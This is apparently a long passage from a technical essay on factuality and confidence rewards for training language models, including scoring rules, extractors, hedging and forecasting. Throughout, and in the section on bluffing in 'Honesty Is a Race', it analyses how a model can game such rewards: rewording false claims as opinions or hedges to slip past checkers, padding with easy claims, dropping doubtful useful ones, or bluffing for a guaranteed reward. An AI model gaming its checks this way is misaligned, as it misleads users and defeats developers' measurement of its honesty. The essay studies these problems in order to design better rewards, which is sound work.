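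Counting phrases wouldn't be enough. For each factual assertion in the original model's answers, annotators who don't know which reward each copy received should record whether the new answer states it, hedges it, attributes it to someone, presupposes it or leaves it out. Readers could then answer a question such as "Do statins damage memory?" If those who saw "I think statins are bad for the memory" were as likely to say yes as those who saw the plain claim, the rewording would have done little to protect them.

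Suppose the loophole raised the share of reworded assertions from 5% to 8%. An experiment would need about 1,060 assertions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If each answer contained ten assertions, each group would need 106 answers, and more in practice because assertions in the same answer aren't independent. Each group would also need several training runs, since two runs with the same reward can end differently. The annotation would cost far less than the training.

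### Opinions in court and on Facebook

In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled that calling a statement an opinion does not by itself exempt the factual claims in it from libel law. A newspaper column had implied that a high-school wrestling coach lied under oath, and the newspaper argued that the column was opinion. The Court reasoned that "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar", because the speaker implies that they know facts that support it. Statements that nobody could prove false remained protected.

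In *Omnicare* (2015), a company had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that investors can still sue on two grounds. An opinion can contain a false fact, as in "we believe our televisions are the sharpest because we own a patent" when there is no patent. It can also mislead by leaving out facts about its basis. For example, investors who read that a company believes its conduct is lawful may assume that it has asked a lawyer.

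Under the approach in *Milkovich*, a claim extractor should still send "I think statins damage memory" to the verifier, because evidence can test the claim. *Omnicare* suggests also checking what advice implies. A patient who reads "I believe a statin is safe for you" may assume that the answer accounts for their other medicines. If it doesn't, the sentence is misleading even though it contains no false claim for the extractor to find.

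Facebook encountered this problem in its fact-checking programme, which generally exempted opinion. In 2019, one of its partners, Science Feedback, rated an opinion article false for calling climate models a failure. Facebook withdrew the rating because it considered the article opinion. After criticism, the company said in 2020 that partners could check opinion pieces based on false information. The dispute shows that when opinion is exempt, whoever decides what counts as opinion also decides what gets checked. In a factuality reward, the extractor makes that decision, perhaps thousands of times in each training step.

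### Extracting implied claims

An extractor could list the facts that a sentence implies, as the courts do. For example, it would extract "Statins damage memory" from "Stay off statins to protect your memory". If it recovers the implied claim with probability *e*, the gain from relabelling is multiplied by 1 − *e*. Relabelling the false claim in the earlier example gains 0.051, so an extractor that recovered 80% of such claims would reduce the gain to about 0.010.

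The main objection to extracting implied claims is that implications depend on the reader. "Ask your doctor about your memory before you start" may suggest a danger to one patient and sound like routine advice to another. An extractor that infers too much could cause an answer to be penalised for claims it never made. Existing tools are designed to avoid this. Magomere and colleagues require every claim to follow from the original sentence, and their training reward penalises additions that the text doesn't support. An extractor for implied claims would need looser rules, and annotators would probably agree less about its output.

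It would also have to keep honest hedges. If it reduced "It is unclear whether statins damage memory" to "Statins damage memory", the verifier would reject a reasonable sentence. The verifier would instead need to check whether the evidence is unclear.

### Checking whole answers

A pass-or-fail reward like Binary RAR doesn't use an extractor, so a model can't avoid checks by wording claims in ways an extractor would miss. Its verifier could flag "I think statins are bad for the memory" as conflicting with the trial results. In principle, it could also detect a misleading arrangement of true sentences.

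But a pass-or-fail test for contradiction may strengthen the incentive to hedge. Suppose a doubtful claim has a 50% chance of passing and the rest of the answer has a 60% chance. The whole answer then has a 30% chance of passing if the model states the claim, 57% if it weakens the claim to a "may" sentence that passes 95% of the time, and 60% if it deletes the claim. Weakening the claim therefore raises the expected reward by 0.27, about five times the gain from relabelling a certainly false claim under the precision term. Deletion is still slightly better, but a preference term that favours fuller answers could easily reverse that. Binary RAR did little damage to general quality, which is evidence against severe vagueness but doesn't measure hedging.

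### Limiting hedges

The penalty in *ClaimDiff-RL* takes little compute and is effective for the phrases on its list, but it would penalize honest uncertainty in advice. The statin answer gives the number of people who benefit as "about three or four" in 100, which is the most that NICE's figures allow for a risk of 9%. The penalty would count two hedges here, because "about" is on the list and "three or four" is an alternative between numbers. Answers with fewer than 90 words, like this one, are not allowed any hedges without penalty, so these two would reduce its reward by about 18%. Replacing the phrase with "seven" would avoid this penalty, although the number would be wrong.

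The judge's rule in *ClaimDiff-RL* is fairer because it treats a hedge as an error only when the evidence is clear. But to apply it to advice, the judge would have to know how clear the evidence is, and a search that finds one confident website might mislead it. Limits on hedging could also reinforce an existing bias in preference scores. *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on why models sound more certain than they should, argues that users rate models lower for abstaining and that preference data therefore punishes admitted uncertainty. It recommends rewards and raters that value justified doubt, which is the opposite of a hedge penalty.

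Developers can reduce what a model gains from hedging without penalising it. For one of their baselines, Chen, Asai and colleagues trained on pairs of answers that differed in factuality but by less than 10% in length, so that the model couldn't learn to gain by writing longer or shorter answers. Developers could match pairs on the number of hedges in the same way. This only works for training on pairs, and it wouldn't stop the model from switching to vague wording that nobody had thought to count.

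*Think Through Uncertainty* changes the formula instead. The model writes a confidence next to each claim, and the factuality reward in the final stage of training is

Σ (z − ε)

where *z* is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, and ε is a fixed cost per claim. Stating a claim pays when its chance of being correct is above ε, however accurate the rest of the answer is. If ε were 0.2, the model would have no reason to hide a claim with an even chance of being right, whereas under the precision term in the earlier example it would. The reward also updates only the words of the claims and leaves the stated confidence alone, so this stage doesn't directly teach the model to change how sure it sounds. The model could still make the claims themselves vaguer. A low ε also encourages it to include many doubtful claims, which puts more of the burden on the stated confidence.

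### Auditing the unchecked part

Developers could also sample the sentences that the extractor drops and have people or a separate model look for facts in them. A fall in the number of claims per sentence would be a simple warning sign, but it would need to be measured on a fixed set of questions because the ratio depends heavily on the type of request. When Song and colleagues ran VeriScore's extractor on GPT-4's answers, it found 2.08 claims per sentence in biographies, 0.92 in replies to ordinary chatbot requests and 0.03 in stories. The ratio would also fall if the model gave more genuine advice and fewer facts.

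A classifier of claim types would give more detail. In *Just the Facts*, specific empirical claims made up 47.6% of the AI's claims under the baseline instructions but 9.9% in the "No Facts" condition. Conversations in that condition averaged 0.7 such claims, compared with about 13 in the other conditions. The classifier can therefore detect a very large shift, but relabelling might change only a few sentences in a hundred.

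The auditors' own judgments are the weak point. In *Peerify*'s collection of claims from peer reviews, two automated labellers disagreed on 38.2% of subjective claims and 41.4% of objective ones. Subjective claims were no harder to label consistently, but this much disagreement makes both kinds of label unreliable without human review. More capable models may not make the auditors' work easier. Zhu and colleagues found that one model's accuracy on school mathematics rose by up to 56 percentage points over its stages of training, while raters became little better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

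An audit also stays informative only while the model isn't trained on its results. If developers add the results to the reward, the model can learn wordings that the auditors miss, as it could with the original checker. Developers can instead use the results only to decide when to stop a run or change the extractor, but the incentive to relabel remains until they do.

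## How should claims stated with a degree of confidence be scored?

The factuality rewards described so far mostly don't depend on how sure an answer sounds. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right when it writes "NICE tells doctors to offer a statin from a risk of 10%." If the verifier supports the claim, the model gets the same reward whether it states the claim flatly or adds "I'm about 70% sure". The model therefore gains nothing by expressing doubt honestly, although it may gain by hedging in a way that avoids the check. A better reward would be highest when the stated confidence matches the chance of being right. Statisticians have long known how to score a single forecast this way, but long answers are harder to score.

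A model's confidence in a claim is separate from any probability inside the claim. "Three or four people in 100 benefit" describes a frequency, and a model can state that frequency with 70% or 99% confidence.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Let *q* be the stated confidence, and let *z* be 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it isn't. The two most common scores are

Brier score = (q − z)²

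logarithmic score = log q if the claim is correct, log(1 − q) if it is wrong

The Brier score measures error, so lower is better, whereas higher is better for the logarithmic score as written here. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report gives a worse expected score.

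The proof for the Brier score is short. If the claim has a chance *p* of being correct, the expected error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is smallest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true confidence. Overstating it by 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected penalty, and overstating by 30 points adds 0.09. The logarithmic score also has its best expected value at q = p.

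Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between *q* and *z*, a model with a 70% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%. Training on that score would teach the model to overstate its confidence.

For the claim about NICE, the model has three options.

| What the answer does | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
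|---|---|---|
| States the claim flatly (100%) | 0.30 | −∞ |
| States it at 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| Leaves it out | no score | no score |

Under both scores, the model does better on average by stating the claim at 70% than by stating it flatly. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for a wrong claim made with complete certainty, so developers who train on it usually cap the penalty. Neither score assigns a value to an omitted claim. If the reward is minus the Brier score and an omitted claim counts as zero, the model does best by writing nothing.

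Propriety also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average reward. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success. Under the paper's quadratic payment rule, an honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A report of 50% earns 75 either way, which a cautious analyst might prefer. Language models are usually trained to maximize average reward, so risk aversion matters less for them than for human experts.

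### Choosing which claims to make

A model writing a long answer chooses which claims to make, whereas forecasters in a contest answer questions set by someone else. A proper score rewards the model for stating its actual confidence in each claim, but can still encourage it to choose its claims poorly.

The table shows the average reward for four claims if the model states its true confidence in each and their rewards are added together.

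| Claim | Confidence | 1 − error | 0.25 − error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statins are medicines. | 99% | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| NICE tells doctors to offer a statin from a risk of 10%. | 70% | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| The discoverer of statins was born on an even-numbered day. | 50% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Statins cure baldness. | 1% | 0.99 | 0.24 |

With a reward of 1 minus the error, every claim earns at least 0.75, even one that is no better than a coin flip. A model could therefore raise its total reward indefinitely by adding guesses, for example about people's birthdays.

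Averaging over the claims removes the reward for length but favours near-certain claims. Suppose an answer makes nine claims at 95% confidence, for an average reward of 0.953. Adding the claim about NICE lowers the average to 0.936, so the model scores higher by leaving it out. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves this more generally for human forecasters. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.09, which is what honest forecasts at 90% produce, can improve it only by answering questions with a probability above 90% or below 10%. They may score better by skipping a question even when they know its exact probability.

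If the error is subtracted from 0.25, a claim stated with 50% confidence earns nothing, because the expected reward for a claim with probability p becomes (p − 0.5)². But the obvious fact that statins are medicines still earns six times as much as the useful claim about NICE, and so does the claim about baldness if the model labels it almost certainly false.

Switching to another proper score wouldn't solve the problem. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that every proper rule corresponds to a convex function of the forecaster's belief, a result cited in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*. A convex function curves upwards, so its highest value is always at one of the ends, where the forecaster is certain. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) analyses a proper rule that lets people choose which quantity to be scored on. Their best strategy is to pick the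 quantity with the highest expected score and report honestly on it.

One possible remedy is to score the model relative to a reference. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* defines a relative Brier score, which compares a forecaster's error with that of the crowd. For a language model, the reference could be another model's confidence *b* in the same claim, and the reward would be

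(b − z)² − (q − z)²

When the model is honest, this averages (b − p)². Obvious facts and falsehoods earn almost nothing, because the reference model is also sure about them. But an answer about Leon Wildes could still earn a lot for an obscure fact about immigration law.

A developer could instead choose which claims are scored, by fixing a list of statements that matter for each request and scoring the model as if it had said 50% for any it omits. The model would then have no reason to leave out a claim it is 70% confident in, because honestly stating that confidence reduces the expected error from 0.25 to 0.21. Someone would have to write the list, as with the checklists in KLCF.

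### Training on single answers

The problem of choosing claims is smaller when each question has one short answer, and most of the early experiments used such questions. Even there, the model chooses which answer to give. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, warn that a model trained only on calibration could deliberately give wrong answers at zero confidence and score perfectly. Their method, RLCR, therefore adds a reward for being right:

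reward = z − (q − z)²

When the model states its true confidence, p, this score averages p − p(1 − p) = p². The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true confidence in it.

The logarithmic score doesn't work in this formula. Using natural logarithms, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn 0.60 − 0.67, or −0.07, on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model gives it at zero confidence, which is more than the average for any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that their guarantee extends to other proper scores only if those scores are bounded and the reward for correctness is large enough.

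They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one paragraph, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model couldn't always know the answer. The table gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

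| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness, with a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding correctness alone made the model's confidence less reliable on unfamiliar questions than before training. RLCR roughly halved the error there, with little loss of accuracy. The remaining error of 0.21 is still large, and Damani and colleagues note that the model could be highly confident in several contradictory answers. The separate confidence model did nearly as well but requires running two models. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence barely helped on HotpotQA, reducing its error from 0.37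 to 0.34. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses a model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid reinforcement learning. After the model writes an answer, a program reads off the probability *qᵢ* that the model gives to each possible confidence from 0 to 100. Training then minimises

Σ qᵢ · (z − i/100)²

This is the average Brier score over everything the model might have said. Its expected value is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. The same method can work much better for one model than for another. After training on HotpotQA, the average calibration error over five question sets fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral, and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen.

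### Confidence in long answers

Long answers need a confidence for each part. In *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its confidence as a number from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A copy of the original model rates each sentence's accuracy using Google search results as evidence, and the reward is a version of the logarithmic score averaged over the sentences. The team started from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned the format from examples. Reinforcement learning then reduced its calibration error from 26 percentage points to 11 on biographies, and from 15 to 8 on other topics taken from chatbot conversations. When the model only had to rate sentences in a fixed text, the error on biographies fell to 4.

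The reward does little to discourage false sentences that the model rates low. In the code that Zhang and colleagues published, a fully accurate sentence rated 10 earns about 33.1, and a completely false one rated 0 earns about 31.6. The difference comes from a small bonus for accuracy. The team intended the two rewards to be close, because a low rating warns the reader. But a patient might reasonably ask why the answer included a sentence that the model rated 0.

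Because the reward is an average, a model can also raise it by writing more easy sentences. Zhang and colleagues found that answers stayed about as long, varied and accurate as before, and a review of 100 answers per training method found no repetition or copied templates. These results are reassuring, but none of the checks measured relevance.

*Think Through Uncertainty* identifies another problem with GRPO. The answers GRPO compares contain different claims, and the choice of claims affects the score more than honesty does. For example, if the reward is 1 minus the squared error, claims stated with 95% confidence that are right 95% of the time average 0.95, while equally honest claims at 60% average 0.76. This gap of 0.19 is 19 times the 0.01 lost by overstating every confidence by 10 points. The paper's method therefore trains on pairs of answers that make the same claims with different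 confidences, so that only the confidences can make one answer better.

### Scoring what the reader comes to believe

An older method scores a model's writing by how well it helps a reader answer a question. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) asked a Llama 2 model to write a paragraph about the subject of a trivia question. A reader then used only that paragraph to give a probability to each possible answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

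This largely solves the problem of choosing claims. The model doesn't set the question, and filler earns no reward because it doesn't help the reader answer. For the statin request, a developer could test whether the patient can estimate how many people in 100 benefit. The model would have to include that figure and convey how reliable it is. The developer still has to pick questions that matter, and the method can't test a question without a known answer, such as "Should I take a statin?"

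Band and colleagues trained their model using small models that simulate a reader, much as a reward model simulates raters. In the final tests, which included human readers, the trained model's text led readers to better-calibrated forecasts than text from a model trained only for factuality, with similar or better accuracy. The trained model also wrote biographies with phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence". Band and colleagues acknowledge that some of its gain in accuracy on biographies came from making less precise claims.

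### How likely is "likely"?

Many answers express confidence in words, which a program must convert into numbers before it can compute a score. For the biographies, Band and colleagues gave a language model a short list of phrases with the probabilities that people assigned to them in a 1990 study by Wallsten, and let the model estimate probabilities for other phrases. Li and colleagues tested ConfTuner with the words "high", "medium" and "low", but measured only whether correct answers got higher ratings than wrong ones, because the words have no defined probabilities.

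A fixed list hides differences between readers. Suppose a model with 70% confidence writes "likely", and the list gives that word a value of 70%. The program sees perfect calibration. But if one patient understands "likely" as 55% and another as 90%, their extra Brier errors are 0.0225 and 0.04, an average of 0.031. In general, the average extra error is

(average reading − p)² + variance of the readings

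Changing the word can reduce the first term, but the second remains as long as readers disagree. Writing "about 70%" should reduce the second term as well.

Band and colleagues define a text as calibrated only for a particular reader, which allows for such differences between readers. Their experiments probably understate these differences, because the researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer. A patient who has heard that statins are dangerous will instead combine that belief with what the answer says.

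### Leaving out doubtful claims

Instead of showing its confidence, a model can use it to decide what to say. If a wrong claim costs λ times as much as a right one earns, stating a claim pays when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

A claim held with 70% confidence is worth stating if the penalty for a mistake is less than about 2.3 times the reward for a correct claim. This is a form of Chow's rule, a result from 1970. That limit seems reasonable for a birth date, but for a drug interaction the acceptable risk depends on what happens if the patient relies on a wrong claim or never hears a right one.

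*Only Say What You Know* introduces calibration-aware generation, which trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable before it answers. For the training examples, VeriScore checked the steps, and GPT-5 rewrote the answers to drop or soften anything based on unreliable ones. In a sample of 1,000, the rewriting raised the average share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. Smaller models were then trained further with a stronger model correcting their outputs. Average F1@K over five tests rose from 65.6 to 70.6 for Qwen3-8B and from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. Both gains were larger than those from the VeriScore reward or Binary RAR. VeriScore both labelled the training examples and scored the results, so some of the gain may reflect what VeriScore accepts.

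Another approach is to choose the threshold statistically. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) scored each claim by how closely it matched retrieved documents that were relevant to the question. Using 30 questions with checked claims, they set the threshold so that about 95% of new answers should contain no unsupported claim. Across two models and three sets of questions, removing claims that scored below the threshold raised the share of fully supported answers from 56–76% to 96–97%.

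However, an empty answer counts as fully supported. The filter kept only 4–31% of the claims and left 49–90% of the answers empty. In the most extreme case, only 9.7% of answers still contained any claims, and roughly 3–4% of all answers contained an unsupported one. So 29–43% of the non-empty answers still contained an unsupported claim, which is within the range for unfiltered answers. Each test used only 60 questions, but the example shows that a guarantee can hold mainly because the answers are empty.

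### When a bluff pays better

All these methods assume that a checker can eventually score the claim. When an answer can also contain statements that nobody checks, the model will compare what each kind pays. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this by training small models to judge computer programs. The verdict "correct" always earned *b*, even when the program had a bug. The verdict "buggy" earned *r* if the model also gave an input that made the program fail, and nothing otherwise. On a program with a bug, "correct" is therefore a bluff with a guaranteed reward. If the model finds a failing input with probability *p*, the honest attempt pays more on average when

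p · r / b > 1

One of the models had a *p* of 0.735, so *r* had to be more than 1.36 times *b*. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven set-ups, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, where the guaranteed reward was for "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model almost always taking the guaranteed reward. Runs with a ratio well below 1 usually did, but some just below 1 recovered because the model got better at the honest task. In the logic puzzles, a simple classifier could still tell most true cases from false ones using the bluffing models' internal activations, so these models still had the information they needed to answer honestly.

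Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily also caused errors. After training at a ratio of 3, the two programming models called only 45% and 52% of the correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before.

The experiments used small models and narrow tasks, but the comparison also applies to mixed tasks. If the reward is 0.25 minus the error, the claim about NICE earns 0.04 on average. A model would earn more by using the same space for an unchecked remark that reliably gets more than 0.04 from the judge. A developer could raise the weight on checked claims, but that would also raise the reward for trivial claims that are certain to be true.

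### Relevance, importance and the recommendation

An answer can be perfectly calibrated and still unhelpful. The Brier score, like factual precision, weights every claim equally. Developers could give important claims more weight and keep the score proper, as long as the weight doesn't depend on the stated confidence or on whether the claim turns out to be true.

The recommendation is harder to score. If an answer says "I'm 80% confident that you should take a statin," no later event would show whether 80% was right, because the advice depends partly on how much the patient minds taking tablets.

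A model's confidence in the facts should still affect its advice. Suppose the model is 70% sure that a statin benefits 3.5 people in 100 and 30% sure that it benefits seven. Its best estimate is then 4.55 in 100. Suppose also that a patient considers heart disease or a stroke 25 times as bad as ten years of tablets. If 3.5 in 100 benefit, the illness would have to be at least 29 times as bad to justify the statin, so this patient shouldn't take it. At 4.55 in 100, the threshold drops to 22 times, and the tablets are worth taking. A model could state both probabilities honestly, earn the best possible expected score for them, and still base its advice to this patient on 3.5 alone.

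## How should contested, probabilistic and time-sensitive claims be treated?

A confidence score works only if someone can eventually decide whether the claim was correct. That is difficult for three kinds of claim common in advice. Suppose a homeowner whose mortgage deal is about to end asks, "I have £20,000 to spare. Should I repay part of my mortgage or invest the money?" The answer might include these sentences, with invented figures.

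| Sentence | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Lenders charge about 5% for a new five-year fixed mortgage. | It is true at some dates and false at others. |
| A share fund has a 70% chance of returning more than 5% a year over those five years. | It gives a probability for an event that happens only once. |
| Shares are too expensive at the moment. | Experts disagree about the evidence. |

### One label for three problems

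A verifier that checks whether sources support each claim could reject all three. It might find only last year's mortgage rate, no source that gives exactly 70%, and analysts who contradict each other about share prices. Rehman and Yeh gave their verifier separate labels for irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual claims, but only "supported" claims counted towards the score. A model rewarded for precision would then score higher by leaving out the current rate, the risk or the dispute.

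More labels help only if they separate cases that should be treated differently. In the verifier prompt for *ClaimCheck* (2025), a claim counts as refuted if no credible source supports it. In the prompt for *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), missing evidence has its own label, and "conflicting" applies only to disagreements that can't be resolved by, for example, a later date or a correction.

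Human fact-checkers use incompatible labels too. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, collected 61,514 claims in 30 languages and converted the fact-checkers' verdicts to a five-point scale from false to true, so "half-true" became "partly false/misleading". A point on that scale doesn't show whether a claim was outdated, uncertain or disputed. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five models they tested, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims.

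### When experts disagree

Many fact-checking datasets give each claim one correct label. AmbiFC (Glockner et al., 2024) instead keeps annotators' disagreements over about 10,000 claims. ConflictingQA (2024) pairs contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, with web pages that give opposing answers.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) combines ConflictingQA with four other datasets, for a total of 2,293 examples. Its method compares a claim with each document separately. The evidence conflicts if at least one document supports the claim and at least one contradicts it. The severity of the conflict is the number of contradicting documents divided by the number that either support or contradict the claim. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method correctly determined in 93.5% of examples whether the evidence conflicted.

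Systems that have to find their own evidence do much worse. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems on four datasets. The best accuracy on ClimateFEVER, which has a label for conflicting evidence, was 45%. Two Llama models were 20 and 22 percentage points more accurate on that dataset when given evidence chosen by annotators instead of search results. The annotators agreed only weakly about this evidence, with a kappa of 0.33.

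A developer can treat "Shares are too expensive" in three ways.

| Treatment | What earns the reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score the claim itself | Taking the side that the verifier accepts | It can reward unjustified certainty. |
| Score the account of expert views | Reporting correctly how far experts agree | Someone has to measure what experts think. |
| Leave it to preference | Convincing the rater or judge | Nobody checks the facts in the argument. |

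Scoring the claim itself is the weakest option. Suppose a search returns ten pages, six supporting the claim that shares are too expensive and four contradicting it. A verifier that needs only one supporting page would accept both the claim and its opposite. In an example from Liu and colleagues, four of an answer's six claims had evidence on both sides, but this kind of check would give the answer a perfect score. A verifier that follows the majority would accept only the claim that shares are too expensive, although a six-to-four split is hardly decisive.

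Leaving a contested sentence to raters' preferences avoids taking a side in the dispute. But Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that raters who can't judge the dispute may reward the more confident answer. The sentence may also depend on checkable facts, such as how share prices compare with company profits, and a verifier should still test those.

A verifier can better score what an answer says about expert views if someone has measured those views. A survey could show that "most economists think shares are too expensive" is false even if nobody knows whether shares are too expensive. Counting search results is a poor substitute. If five of the six pages that call shares expensive repeat one bank's report, those pages represent only two independent sources, and the opposing view may have four. Without a survey or a good review, the verifier can support only the weaker claim that informed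 people disagree.

Asking models to acknowledge disagreement had little effect in Liu and colleagues' tests. Three models each wrote 100 reports on contentious subjects, using conflicting sources. Without special instructions, 51% to 54% of the claims in the reports had evidence on both sides. Detailed instructions about hedging and attribution lowered that share by about one percentage point for two models and raised it by two points for the third.

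The measure may be part of the problem. If a report says "Bank A calls shares expensive" and "Bank B calls them cheap", the extractor can split this balanced passage into two one-sided claims. Using this score as a reward could then penalise a model for attributing views clearly.

### False balance and majority views

Liu and colleagues' score gives every document equal weight. If nine pages say that repaying a mortgage early reduces the interest, and one wrongly says it doesn't, the claim counts as conflicted. A model trained to lower the score could learn to add "although some people disagree", which is false balance because it presents a settled question as open.

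Following the majority causes the opposite problem. In one of their tests, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it. It changed to the wrong answer after receiving feedback about conflicts among its sources, several of which said that chewing was illegal. The *ClaimCheck* prompt applies its conflict label only when reputable sources directly contradict each other, not when only a few sources disagree. That protects against an inaccurate website, but could also hide a well-founded minority view.

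Weighting sources by reliability should reduce both errors, but automatic weighting has shown little benefit so far. When Liu and colleagues had a model assess how trustworthy its sources were before revising its answers, accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%. For common financial questions, a developer could choose the expert surveys and official reports in advance, though someone would still have to decide who counts as an expert.

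### A probability for one event

If the share fund returns only 3% a year, the 70% forecast may still have been right, because it allowed a 30% chance of falling short. A return of 8% wouldn't prove the forecast right. A verifier that waited five years and then marked such forecasts true or false would reject 30% of a perfect forecaster's 70% claims.

Many outcomes together are more informative than one. Suppose one forecaster's "70%" events happen 70% of the time and another's happen 60% of the time. It takes about 170 independent events to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

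Market history provides few cases for checking a probability about five-year returns, because a century contains only 20 non-overlapping five-year periods. If shares returned more than 5% a year in 14 of them, the observed frequency is 70%, but a 95% confidence interval for the underlying probability runs from about 48% to 85%.

The estimate also depends on the reference group, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar. Suppose shares were unusually expensive at the start of six of the 20 periods and beat 5% in only two of those six. The homeowner's chance is then 70% based on all 20 periods but 33% based on the six expensive ones. Choosing between these groups requires a view on whether shares are expensive now and whether that matters, so the dispute over valuation also affects the probability. Similarly, the 9% risk in the statin example depended on the choice of calculator.

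A verifier can check today whether the sentence "Shares returned more than 5% a year in 14 of the past 20 five-year periods" is true, and whether the answer names the group that frequency comes from. Applying the frequency to this homeowner's next five years is a forecast, which only later outcomes can test.

### Training on what happened later

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about events in the news. One question was whether a future report would put American consumer price inflation at 4% or more. The model received only information available before a cutoff date and gave a probability. A separate program used later news to determine the outcome, and a proper scoring rule set the reward.

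On 965 new questions, training with the Brier score reduced the average error from 0.186 to 0.165. Always answering 28.5%, the share of these events that happened, would give an error of 0.204. Calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.057 with the Brier score and to 0.043 with the logarithmic score. The Brier-trained model improved less at ranking events that happened above events that did not, going from 0.725 to 0.751 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Much of the gain may therefore come from more realistic probabilities rather than better foresight. The main comparison used one training run per scoring rule, and three of the five researchers work for the company whose software generated the questions.

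In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast the same event on several dates, letting it search only the news available by each date. The best forecast changes as evidence arrives, even though the outcome stays the same. Accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and the Brier score, which here covers questions with several possible answers, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Training on one date per event gave a Brier score of 0.668. Using several dates helped most for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

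A proper score alone doesn't ensure that training rewards honest probabilities. Standard GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers, which changes how much each possible outcome counts. Ye and colleagues' formula implies that if a model's forecasts cluster around a true chance of 70%, training pushes them towards about 84%. In their experiments, dividing by the spread made forecasts too extreme but barely changed accuracy. Both teams left this step out. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) also warns that long training on outcomes can drive forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

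Later information can also leak into the training material. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) produced 52,183 forecasting questions from news articles. They used fixed monthly copies of the news rather than online search, because websites update old articles and later events can affect search rankings. They also removed hints about the answer from the questions. When they skipped this step, training made the model worse at forecasting.

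These methods suit public events that resolve soon. Turtel and colleagues used questions about events 7 to 90 days ahead, whereas the homeowner's forecast covers five years. A developer could train on short-term questions about inflation and interest rates and hope that the calibration carries over. Chandak, Goel and colleagues found better calibration on several unrelated benchmarks, but none of these studies tested five-year investment returns or private events, such as whether this homeowner will lose their job.

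### Claims that go out of date

The mortgage rate is the easiest of the three cases, because it can be checked like any other fact once the claim has a date and the verifier has evidence from that date. An old rate can change the advice. Repaying £20,000 early saves about £1,000 a year in interest at 5% but only £400 at 2%, so a page from a period of low rates would make investing look better than it is.

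A recent search can return old evidence. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), a paper about vetting merchants, recommends recording separately when information took effect, when a source published it, when a system retrieved it and when someone used it. Suppose a lender raises its rate on 1 October, and on 7 October the verifier opens a copy of the lender's page saved in September. The copy is evidence of the September rate, not the current one.

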